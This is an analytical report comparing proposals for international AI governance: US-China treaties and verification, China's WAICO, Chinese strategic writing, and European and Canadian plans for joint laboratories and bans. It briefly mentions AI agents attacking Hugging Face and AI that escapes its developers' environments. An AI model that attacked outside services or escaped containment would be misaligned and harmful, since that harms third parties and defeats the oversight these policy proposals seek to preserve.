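The United States and China would have equal power under the treaty. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and each could veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. In any member country, a training run that needed approval would require written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Countries outside the council could suggest amendments but couldn't vote on them. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan gives up the American lead in AI. Amodei sees that lead as the main protection against autocracy, but Scher and colleagues think it offers no protection from superintelligence itself.

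### What if China cheats?

The main objection to any such treaty is that China might sign it and secretly continue. Scher and colleagues expect both governments to suspect each other of hiding chips, so they don't rely on voluntary declarations. Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared data centres by tracking chip sales and electricity use. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum abroad. Both governments would run their own verification and receive everything the technical body learned. The team argues that hiding a leading AI project would be hard because such a project needs thousands of specialised chips.

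The draft requires a country to open a suspected site to a surprise inspection within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council has approved the inspection by consensus. China and the United States both sit on the council, so either could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services and the threat of force. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could carry out cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb AI hardware. The council would review the action but wouldn't have to approve it beforehand. MIRI's treaty would thus legalise the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect without a treaty.

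The authors also argue that a government would have no motive to cheat if it believed superintelligence would escape its control. But this argument applies only to governments that hold that belief. Aguirre says that China and the United States must each decide independently not to build superintelligence, and he admits that the world has a poor record of stopping major powers from developing technologies they badly want. Verification can reassure two governments that already want to stop, but it would be much less effective against one that still thought it could win the race.

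Scher and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. A few researchers trying a new approach on ordinary computers would be hard to detect. The treaty also leaves existing chips intact, so a government that openly broke it might advance quickly. Finally, the draft is meant to take effect before AI can automate much of AI research. After that, governments would have to control how people run AI models as well as how they train them, and the team expects those controls to be more invasive.

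### The American role

Both plans depend heavily on American power. Aguirre uses the reach of American chip companies to start a global pause, and Washington could take most of MIRI's suggested first steps, such as tracking AI chips and setting up hotlines with Beijing. MIRI's precedents for using force include the 2025 Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. Both plans also include export controls, but whereas Amodei wants to use them to keep China behind, Aguirre and MIRI want China to help deny chips to countries that refuse to join.

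Aguirre also addresses American security officials directly. A commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. He argues that this would provoke China to start its own, and proposes an Apollo programme for secure, controllable AI instead. His plan still doesn't frame AI as a race, because a good outcome under it doesn't depend on America staying ahead.

MIRI's team concedes that governments don't yet have the political will for its treaty. It sketches a slower route that begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two governments would then share confidential information about powerful systems and notify each other of large training runs, with binding limits to follow later.

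### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies made a more modest request in the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools ..." to pace automated AI development, as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which also hit Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

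The signers worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they included senior executives. By early August, 1,324 people had signed, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), who names Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence among them. Zvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter as companies.

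The signers ask for the ability to slow down if that becomes necessary, not for a slowdown now. Someone who wants to beat China can also support that request. Willison writes that shortly before the letter appeared, Amodei had again warned about authoritarian governments building more powerful models than America's. In his September essay, Amodei still supported export controls. The request treats AI as a shared problem, but signing it isn't good evidence that someone has rejected the race. Some signers also may not be American by affiliation, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

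### Senator Sanders's panel

Calling for cooperation alongside Chinese experts draws political criticism in Washington. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists and called for more international cooperation on AI regulation. Transformer reports that conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Doug Kelly, head of the Meta-funded advocacy group American Edge Project, claimed that Chinese propaganda was aimed at stopping Americans from building data centres and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard.

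Bessent at least offered a different view of the danger, while the other critics attacked Sanders's associations and suggested that he was serving Chinese interests. Such attacks could discourage politicians who privately agree with him, although we can't tell how many from a single episode. Washington still seemed open to some cooperation. Around the same time, according to Transformer, the Wall Street Journal reported that the United States and China were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading them.

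## Chinese proposals, and whether China is racing

Chinese officials would come to such talks with a position their government has developed publicly since 2023. They say that AI should benefit every country, that each country should govern it in its own way, and that the United Nations should be at the centre of any global system. The government also announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. These positions are compatible, since a country can share a technology and still want to be the best at it. But Americans who want democracies to lead in AI tend to believe the 2017 ambition and discount the rest, while their critics tend to do the reverse.

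### The official line since 2023

Xi proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), an analysis by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, highlights two of its principles. The first is that governments should respect each other's sovereignty over how they use AI. The second is that they should develop AI under the UN as a public good that narrows the gap between rich and poor countries. A country joining Amodei's coalition would have to reject AI-powered repression at home, whereas China's sovereignty principle leaves that choice to each government.

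On 26 July 2025 China released a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The plan, as printed in Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens by describing AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind". At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organisation for AI. Beijing presented the organisation as a "useful supplement" to the UN, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025).

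The White House had published *America's AI Action Plan* that same week. Transformer reports that Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai at the time and heard a Chinese participant complain about the plan's first line, which is about global dominance. The participant said it made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The remark is anonymous and second-hand, but it suggests that Chinese experts disagree about safety more than their publications show.

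Xi Jinping gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in July 2026, his first time attending, according to the German broadcaster DW. *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum hosted at Stanford University, describes a tense background in which Washington and Beijing were trading cybersecurity measures aimed at frontier models and American companies kept warning about China's rise. Beijing therefore had good reason to use the conference to pitch an alternative.

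The official English text of Xi's speech contains four "observations". He asked governments to keep AI under human control, help poorer countries, encourage open-source development and make sure that AI doesn't erode the differences between civilisations. He wants a global framework based on consensus "at an early date", but he didn't say what it should forbid. He also asked for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to make AI safe, which could mean anything from a hotline to a ban on dangerous models.

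Just after saying in the speech that AI must stay under human control, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept". China's foreign ministry has used similar language to criticise US limits on chip exports. In October, the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil, because chips sold there might end up in China. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule another case of "overstretching the concept of national security" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 17, 2026*, 2026).

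Xi's appeal for common safety comes with a demand to drop export controls, which would help Chinese AI companies. His concern about human control may still be sincere. But an American government that accepted the whole proposal would give up export controls, which Amodei considers a major source of the American lead.

### What WAICO can do

China and 28 other countries signed the founding agreement of the organisation Li proposed, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes the "beneficial, safe and fair" development of AI, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the ceremony. The next day he called WAICO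 a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, the Kenyan broadcaster KBC (2026) reported.

A Council of member states makes WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can also admit observers and set up working groups. SESEC lists three priorities for WAICO: training people and helping developing countries obtain AI technology, matching countries that need AI applications with suppliers, and supporting the UN's existing digital and development goals. None of these involves inspecting data centres or limiting what developers may train. WAICO might help a country use AI well, but it gives its members no obvious way to slow the arrival of superintelligence. It also has no authority over the leading American companies, because the United States hasn't joined.

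The voting rules could matter a great deal in the first months. Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law, explains that two-thirds of the members make a quorum. The Council must first try to reach consensus, and if it fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. If all 29 original signatories were members, 20 would make a quorum and 14 votes would be enough. (Magliveras puts the number at 13, but two-thirds of 20 is slightly more than that.)

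But the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, and Magliveras points out that nobody knows when the other signatories will follow. With three members, two would be a quorum and two votes would be enough to pass a decision. China and one partner could then, in principle, adopt rules of procedure that dozens of later members would inherit.

China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, Guo said that China was the first country to ratify it and that WAICO had 38 founding members (Cao and Sun, 2026, *Foreign Ministry: More Countries Welcome to Join the World AI Cooperation Organization*, in Chinese). He said the organization would focus on practical cooperation and training for the Global South.

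SESEC names 37 of the members. Sixteen are in Asia, where SESEC counts China and Russia. Thirteen are in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). Eight of the 37 joined after the ceremony. Five of those (Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam) signed together on 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

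SESEC's list includes no leading Western democracy, and neither Japan nor India is on it. But Brazil and South Africa, both democracies, belong to WAICO, so it is not a club of autocracies. African and Latin American governments also have their own reasons for joining. Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, three of the five countries in the American chip rule, are members too.

China is still recruiting members for WAICO. In November, Foreign Minister Wang Yi invited more Mekong countries to join, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 5, 2026* (2026). Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Vietnam were already members, so the invitation was probably meant for Thailand, whose prime minister had praised WAICO in Shanghai but had not signed.

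SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. It leaves open whether the members will shape WAICO's standards or adopt Chinese ones. Most members have little advanced AI of their own. If they take their training, applications and standards from China, WAICO will spread Chinese technology in the way David Sacks wants to spread the American technology stack. WAICO was founded to widen access, but it could then also help China win the contest for market share that Sacks has in mind.

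### An expert plan centred on the UN

Experts working with the World Internet Conference, a Beijing organisation that grew out of a Chinese government event, have proposed stronger institutions than WAICO. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who co-wrote the 2018 warning about race rhetoric, led the programme on AI safety and governance that produced the proposal. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) start by observing that models and data cross borders, so no country can escape the risks or contain them with its own rules.

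They support this with a count of reported AI incidents, which rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The count comes from a monitor that collects news reports, so some of the rise must reflect greater press interest. It also mixes privacy breaches with security failures and provides little evidence about the danger of losing control of a superintelligence, but the argument that risks cross borders doesn't depend on the count.

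Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh propose a system with the UN at its centre, and they look for lessons in four existing institutions:

- The International Atomic Energy Agency combines inspections with technical help, which suggests how governments could check compliance.
- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change regularly assesses uncertain science, and AI also needs such assessments.
- The World Trade Organization settles disputes between governments with binding rulings.
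- The World Health Organization's regulations oblige countries to report outbreaks, much as they might have to report dangerous AI incidents.

Part of this already exists. In 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to set up an independent scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on governing it. The parts with binding force would be much harder to build. Inspectors would struggle to tell what a data centre is doing, an objection already raised against Amodei's plan. The trade organisation's appeals body stopped functioning in 2019 after the United States refused to approve new judges, and a powerful country that dislikes a ruling could do the same to any tribunal for AI.

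A UN-centred system would give smaller countries more influence than MIRI's draft treaty, under which the United States and China would each hold a veto. It might also move more slowly, since nearly 200 governments take longer to agree than two. People who expect superintelligence within a few years therefore have reason to prefer the bilateral route, while those who think a deal between two powers would be unfair or wouldn't last have reason to prefer the UN.

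Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh call safety the "foremost objective" of the system and inclusiveness its "cornerstone". Their proposed measures frame AI as a shared problem, with a strong emphasis on development access. They also criticise export controls, citing the American research organisations RAND and Brookings to argue that such controls have failed to stop AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them. Nvidia makes much the same argument in Washington, so the argument is not unique to Chinese authors.

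It is hard to say how Chinese this plan is. One of its two leaders works in Britain, and the contributors include the British computer scientist Wendy Hall and academics in Germany, Brazil and Russia. But all 14 members of the writing group work at Chinese institutions. Other contributors come from the technology companies Alibaba, Tencent and ZTE, and from the online arms of the state broadcaster and of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. The text uses the official slogan of a "community with a shared future for humankind". The state could comfortably endorse this expert proposal, so it is limited evidence of opinions outside the state.

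### What China plans at home

If the cooperative language were a cover for a race to AGI, the Chinese government's plans for its own officials and companies should show some sign of it. The best evidence of such a race is the 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan. In *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, the political scientist Jinghan Zeng notes that the State Council, China's cabinet, made integrating AI with "the economy, society and national defense" a primary objective. The plan covers military command and defence equipment, and one of its six key tasks is to link military and civilian AI more closely.

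The Chinese plan also owes a good deal to American ideas. Jinghan Zeng reports that foreign analysts found considerable similarities between the plan and two AI strategy papers the White House published in 2016, from broad objectives to recommendations. Americans then saw the plan as a challenge. In 2017, according to Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

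More recent plans are less dramatic. Transformer describes the AI+ Initiative as China's most comprehensive statement of national AI strategy and reports that it never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The initiative aims to spread AI applications through industry, most urgently to boost economic growth and ease the country's demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer considers this cautious wording, which commits the government to no particular approach. It is also a weaker commitment than a pledge to build AGI first.

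The government's comparisons fit these plans. China's economic planning agency has likened AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and Xi named the same three inventions in Shanghai. A country that sees AI as similar to electricity will care more about how many factories use it than about who gets a particular model first. Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons, so he worries more about who is first. But the comparison with steam isn't entirely peaceful, because countries that industrialised early used their advantage to dominate those that didn't, and Chinese leaders know that history well.

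The evidence on money and computing power is consistent with the plans. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told Transformer that the party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. Transformer also reports no concerted government effort to centralise control of the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would require. A secret programme wouldn't appear in a five-year plan, so the lack of any visible concentration of chips is better evidence than the wording of public documents, though it only shows what Beijing had done by the first half of 2026.

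### What Chinese companies want

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. But Zhipu had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Transformer that Chinese developers are "racing along other axes", such as efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines.

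Chinese scientists also disagree about what AGI would require. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that larger language models will lead to it. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think a true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. If they are right, a lead of a few months in language models will matter little, and the country with the best robots and factories may be better placed.

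A supporter of Amodei could answer that China spends less because it has fewer chips, not because it wants AGI less. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, partly supports this. According to Transformer, she thinks betting everything on computing power makes little sense for Chinese companies with few advanced chips and less money, and that spreading AI through the economy suits a country with strong industry and plenty of data.

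Her explanation doesn't make clear what Chinese companies would do if they could get more chips. They might buy many more and race to AGI, in which case export controls are preventing a race, or they might carry on much as before, in which case the controls are aimed at a plan the companies don't have. Their behaviour during a chip shortage can't settle this, because it would be the same in either case.

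### How Chinese military writers see the United States

Chinese authors writing for other Chinese specialists sound much more competitive than Xi did in Shanghai. Jinghan Zeng searched China's largest academic database for every article with both "intelligent" and "military" in its title. The search found 140 articles from 1988 to 2022, totalling more than 800,000 Chinese characters. He reviewed each one and used software to count words. Most authors were military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts or academics, usually at military institutes, universities or companies.

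Ninety of the 140 articles mention the United States, which comes up more often than all other countries combined. Hardly anyone wrote on the subject before 2015. Interest grew quickly after the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy, a plan to preserve its military advantage with new technology, and after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players of the board game Go. The most cited article is about what AlphaGo could mean for war.

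A co-author of that article, Hu Xiaofeng of the army's National Defence University, argued elsewhere in 2016 that a country that fell behind in tanks or computer networks could gradually catch up, but that with intelligent weapons "war may not give you time". Aschenbrenner says something similar about superintelligence. Another author, Wang Li of a state-owned electronics company, warned that "being backward means being under the control of others".

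Jinghan Zeng finds, however, that these writers are mostly concerned with catching up. They admire American technology, copy American ideas and worry about a widening gap. Most would be content with parity, so they don't frame AI development as a race. Washington may find the difference hard to see, because a rival trying to catch up will at first buy the same equipment as one trying to get ahead. Zeng warns that such fears could lead both countries to build up their forces in response to each other, and so cause the conflict each is afraid of.

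The sample has limits. A search for articles about intelligent warfare mostly finds people who believe in it. Sceptics such as Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned that hasty adoption could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder", are rare among the 140. Some authors work for organisations that would benefit from a larger military budget, as do the American defence contractors who warn about China. The articles are also public, so they don't give the army's official position or its secret plans. They run only to 2022 and cover weapons and command systems. These authors were competing with the United States over military AI, which is different from trying to build superintelligence first.

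### A "dangerous fiction"?

In "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh rejects the story that the United States and China are racing for a decisive strategic advantage. As quoted by Transformer, he calls it a "dangerous fiction", because it distorts what China is doing and because it could come true if governments act on it. His claim is consistent with Chinese companies competing hard and the army wanting better drones, since neither means that the state is trying to reach AGI first in order to dominate the world.

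His American opponents have often claimed more than they could show. Besides Altman's claim about a Manhattan Project, Transformer mentions that Alexandr Wang told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Altman wanted public money, and Wang's company sold AI services to the Pentagon. Jinghan Zeng cites a 2021 Reuters report in which the Pentagon's former software chief said that China had already won.

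A better case for worrying about China is that, even without a secret project, it could start a race from a strong position if its government decided next year that AGI was decisive. Chinese models are only months behind American ones, the founders of several companies want AGI, and the government can direct companies and resources more easily than the US government can. Aschenbrenner makes this kind of argument. He predicts that the Communist Party will recognise the importance of AGI and doesn't claim that it already has, so evidence about Chinese policy in early 2026 can't refute his forecast.

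Ó hÉigeartaigh's point about self-fulfilling stories is the best reply to that forecast. If American race talk and chip controls would convince Beijing that AGI is decisive, then preparing for a Chinese race makes one more likely. The complaint Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai fits this account. So does the way Chinese strategists reacted to AlphaGo and the Third Offset, treating American advances as a reason to hurry. But the same history suggests that American progress alone may be enough to alarm Beijing, whatever anyone in Washington says.

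Some of the evidence that China is not racing comes partly from one scholar. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the paper on which Transformer's article largely draws, co-led the World Internet Conference project and co-wrote the 2018 paper on race rhetoric, so these sources are not fully independent. However, Sheehan, Chan and Ng reach similar conclusions about China's priorities, and anyone who reads Chinese can check whether the AI+ Initiative mentions AGI.

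The public record up to mid-2026 shows a government that wanted to catch up with American technology, spread AI through its economy and strengthen its army, but not a state project to reach AGI before the United States. That makes a Chinese victory a less urgent concern than Amodei suggests, though it's uncertain how Beijing would respond if American companies came visibly close to superintelligence.

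### Why private Chinese plans are hard to find

Private authors in China rarely publish essays like Aschenbrenner's or Scott's that criticise their own country's companies or government. Publishers need a state licence, and censors and internet platforms remove politically unacceptable writing. A plan for superintelligence is political because it has to take a position on who should control the country's most powerful technology and whether the government's approach is right. An author who disagreed with Xi on either question would take a personal risk.

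Experts' employers add to the problem, because universities and academies are mostly part of the state. The World Internet Conference report and the 140 military articles both illustrate this. Chinese experts argue in public about technical questions, such as whether AGI needs a body or whether the army is adopting AI too quickly, but they have much less room to argue about whether their country should lead the world, share power with the United States or stop.

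Censorship probably isn't the only reason. Graham Webster, a China scholar at Stanford, told Transformer that Americans treat AGI as a "heroic narrative" in which one laboratory opens a new era for humanity, and that he doesn't see this in most Chinese discussion. People who don't expect such a moment have little reason to write a plan for it. Language matters too, because foreign researchers mostly find translated texts, and official bodies translate their own. Jinghan Zeng had to read 140 articles in Chinese to find views that didn't appear in speeches to foreign guests.

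Chinese texts repeat one another, partly because the state selects them, so counting each as an independent opinion would exaggerate the effect of nationality. American private authors disagree openly, which lets a researcher measure how much they differ. The suppressed Chinese opinions aren't necessarily all more cautious than the official line. Some Chinese authors might favour an open race with the United States, and the government would have reasons to keep them quiet too, because it presents itself abroad as the champion of cooperation.

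Chinese scientists can also sign statements with foreign colleagues. For example, the International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from several countries to discuss extreme risks and call for common safety standards. A joint statement shows what Chinese signers are willing to support in public, but not how any signer would have framed the problem alone, because everyone who signs has to accept the wording.

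## European and Canadian proposals: joint institutions, treaties and autonomy

European and Canadian authors publish plans under their own names and criticise each other freely, so their disagreements are easier to see than those of Chinese experts. Most of them live in countries with no frontier AI company. The United States or China could build superintelligence without asking them, so they naturally ask who should be allowed to build it at all. One group wants a single international laboratory to build it, and another wants to ban everyone from building it. A third would accept a project led by the United States, while people worried about dependence want Europe to build its own AI whatever the superpowers do.

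### One laboratory for the world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that one international institution develop advanced AI and that governments ban everyone else from developing it. The ban would cover training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit that MIRI's team chose two years later. Cloud providers, which rent computers to most AI companies, would have to refuse larger jobs. Hausenloy and colleagues think this would require few new domestic enforcement mechanisms because providers already track the size of training runs. Member governments would also keep a directory of advanced chips and deny chips, designs and chipmaking equipment to countries that did not join.

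MAGIC's researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and look for designs they could prove safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly build more capable models; otherwise, they would stop and wait for a scientific breakthrough. The authors expect the first useful results to come from narrow scientific systems, for example in medicine, because members could share such discoveries at almost no cost.

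The security rules resemble those of a nuclear weapons laboratory. Sensitive computers would not be connected to the internet. Staff would undergo background checks and continued monitoring of their private lives, would face prison for leaking secrets, and could not do similar work after they left. Hausenloy and his co-authors take comfort from the Manhattan Project, which the American military kept secret from 1942 to 1946 although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. The precedent is less comforting than they suggest, because Soviet spies inside the project passed on the bomb's design.

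Any country could join, ideally with the United States and China championing the project together. Most members would only enforce the ban and share the benefits, while a small, vetted group of researchers did the most advanced work. The paper doesn't set out how members would vote or divide the costs. This is a serious gap, because MAGIC would own the only advanced AI in the world. Whoever controlled its board, or the territory where it was located, might gain the decisive strategic advantage that the plan tries to deny to any one state. The paper suggests a neutral host such as Singapore, which has good relations with both Washington and Beijing.

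They also allow for a looser arrangement of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, citing Yoshua Bengio, a prominent computer scientist in Montreal. A government that seized one of several laboratories would not have a monopoly, but each additional site would give thieves another way in.

Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, would give a joint laboratory a smaller role. In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), they sort AI by risk. Low-risk systems would need no international rules, and companies could build riskier ones under licence. Only the joint laboratory could develop and run very high-risk AI, and nobody could build AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safety measures existed. A political council, a scientific commission, a standards agency and a body for settling disputes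 would administer the framework. The Canadian plan gives companies more freedom than MAGIC does, but it requires someone to classify systems by risk before they are built.

Both plans frame AI as a shared problem. The word "European" fits some of this work only loosely. MAGIC's title page, for example, lists a school in Singapore, the London AI company Conjecture and Princeton University in the United States.

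The countries ahead in AI would have to give up their lead, which is an obvious difficulty. Hausenloy and colleagues set political feasibility aside, though they imagine that the United States and a few others might impose bans at home first and then build a treaty on them. Their precedent is the Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But manufacturers had a substitute for those chemicals, and no government expected to gain military superiority by producing them secretly.

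### A European laboratory that stops nobody else

Unlike MAGIC, the proposed "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, would not prevent anyone else from building AI. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen floated the idea in 2024. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out a design. It proposes that Europe build trustworthy general-purpose AI, with at least a quarter of staff spending and computing power reserved for basic research, such as finding out what happens inside a model.

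The founding members would be EU and European Economic Area countries, along with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would pay more, vote, and have access to sensitive models. Partial members would work only on less sensitive projects. Each full member would send one political representative to the board, where votes would depend partly on how much each country had invested, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. Admitting new countries could require a supermajority of the founders as well as of all full members. A member that passed technology to outsiders could lose its vote, its access and finally its membership. The proposal cites Russia's veto at the United Nations as an example of what happens when an institution cannot discipline its members.

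The laboratory would do sensitive research in-house under tight security. Universities and companies across Europe would share the rest of the work, so many countries could host part of the project without quarrelling over a single site. The laboratory would publish its early models openly. As models became more dangerous, it would license them to approved firms, and eventually it would keep the most dangerous on its own computers and sell only access to them.

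The proposal puts the cost at €30 to €35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Most of the initial money would come from the EU, national governments and private partners. Licence fees and rent for spare computing capacity would later bring in some income. Because AI chips last about four years, governments would have to keep paying. The proposal recommends long commitments like those of the original CERN, whose members signed up for at least seven years.

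This is a great deal of public money, but still far less than American companies spend. Petropoulos and colleagues note that Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025, but reply that DeepSeek had just done well with modest resources and that progress was coming to depend more on new training methods than on scale. Pataki and Reddel, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, add that catching up will cost more the longer Europe waits. The DeepSeek argument is weaker now. If Chinese companies stay close to American ones partly through distillation, DeepSeek's example suggests that a European laboratory could follow the leaders fairly cheaply, not that it could lead them.

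A laboratory that is behind in general ability might still be worth having, because hospitals and power grid operators may value reliability more than the last few months of progress. The blueprint similarly argues that European firms hesitate to adopt AI without trusted European systems. It also aims to reduce the EU's dependence on foreign technology, which makes autonomy its main framing. It describes Europe leading in areas such as climate and cybersecurity, but its idea of a good outcome doesn't require Europe to overtake the United States or China.

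MAGIC and the CERN for AI are both joint laboratories, but a government could not adopt both plans as written. Training a competitive general-purpose model takes more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit set by the MAGIC treaty, so the treaty would probably make the European laboratory's largest projects illegal.

### Treaties that forbid or restrict

A year after MAGIC, Andrea Miotti, who had by then founded the London nonprofit ControlAI, wrote *A Narrow Path* (2024) with Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport. It assumes that AI threatens human extinction and proposes ways to remove the threat for at least 20 years. Unlike MAGIC, it is not centred on a laboratory. Governments would first pass national laws banning AI systems that improve other AI systems or can break out of the environments in which developers run them, and requiring licences for large models. International institutions would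 then keep these rules from collapsing under rivalry between states. Once both were in place, scientists could work on a science of intelligence and on powerful AI that people can control.

The plan proposes an internationally coordinated response, on the grounds that one state imposing a response on the rest would create its own dangers. Aguirre, by contrast, would have Washington start the process.

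*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a milder treaty. Rebecca Scholefield and Otto Barten work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation. Developers could exceed the treaty's computing threshold if auditors approved the model and the company's information security and governance. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause projects with unacceptable risks. The paper calls the treaty conditional because a pause depends on what the auditors find.

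Their review of earlier proposals shows little agreement on compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as a possible systemic risk, and President Biden's executive order required reports above 10²⁶. The thresholds in the treaty proposals are mostly lower, but range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold difference. Bilge's own draft treaty would allow only a joint laboratory to exceed 10²³ and nobody to exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵. Nearly everyone agrees that governments would have to keep revising the threshold as training became more efficient.

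A conditional treaty is easier to sign than a ban but depends on tests that don't yet exist. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British government's AI Security Institute, which says that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. A model may also behave differently when a tester rewords the question. Scholefield and colleagues therefore propose combining tests with checks on security and management, and letting the rules change as the science improves. Miotti would require developers to show that a model was safe before going on, which would come close to a ban with today's tests.

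Both treaties need the American and Chinese governments to sign. MIRI's draft deals with this by putting the United States and China at the head of the coalition. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* assumes instead that neither will cooperate at first.

### How weaker states would press stronger ones

Amadori and his co-authors, who wrote the plan for Conjecture and ControlAI, had earlier modelled an unrestrained race in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*. They argue that once AI does most AI research, the country with the best AI also improves it fastest, so its lead can only grow. In their model, a middle power can neither win the race nor persuade the leaders to stop. It can ally itself with one superpower and hope that the winner respects its independence, which they call the "Vassal's Wager", but this also fails if the superpower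 loses control of its AI.

They conclude that middle powers should act together, and in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025) they describe an agreement that would work as follows:

1. Countries sign, but the agreement takes effect only when the signatories account for at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its people. Until then, no member has to confront a superpower with too few allies.
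2. Members stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement, and restrict imports of AI services from them.
3. The agreement lists forbidden kinds of AI research and the penalty for each. As an outsider crosses more of these lines, members move from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then to broad embargoes and finally to complete economic isolation. They all act at once, so that any retaliation falls on the whole group.
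4. In extreme cases, members may treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence.
5. As the coalition grows, staying outside costs more. Eventually one superpower could badly damage its rival's project by joining, and the authors hope that this prospect would turn competition into cooperation.

Under the proposal, a country that joined would also accept inspections and limits on training, both taken from MIRI's treaty, so the middle powers would supply the pressure that MIRI's plan lacks.

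Rich middle powers could reach 20 percent of the world's output fairly easily, but the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia together have less than a tenth of the world's people. To meet the population condition, the coalition would need India, or several large developing countries such as Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. The plan largely addresses the fears of rich countries, but it could not begin without governments that may care more about getting access to AI than about stopping it.

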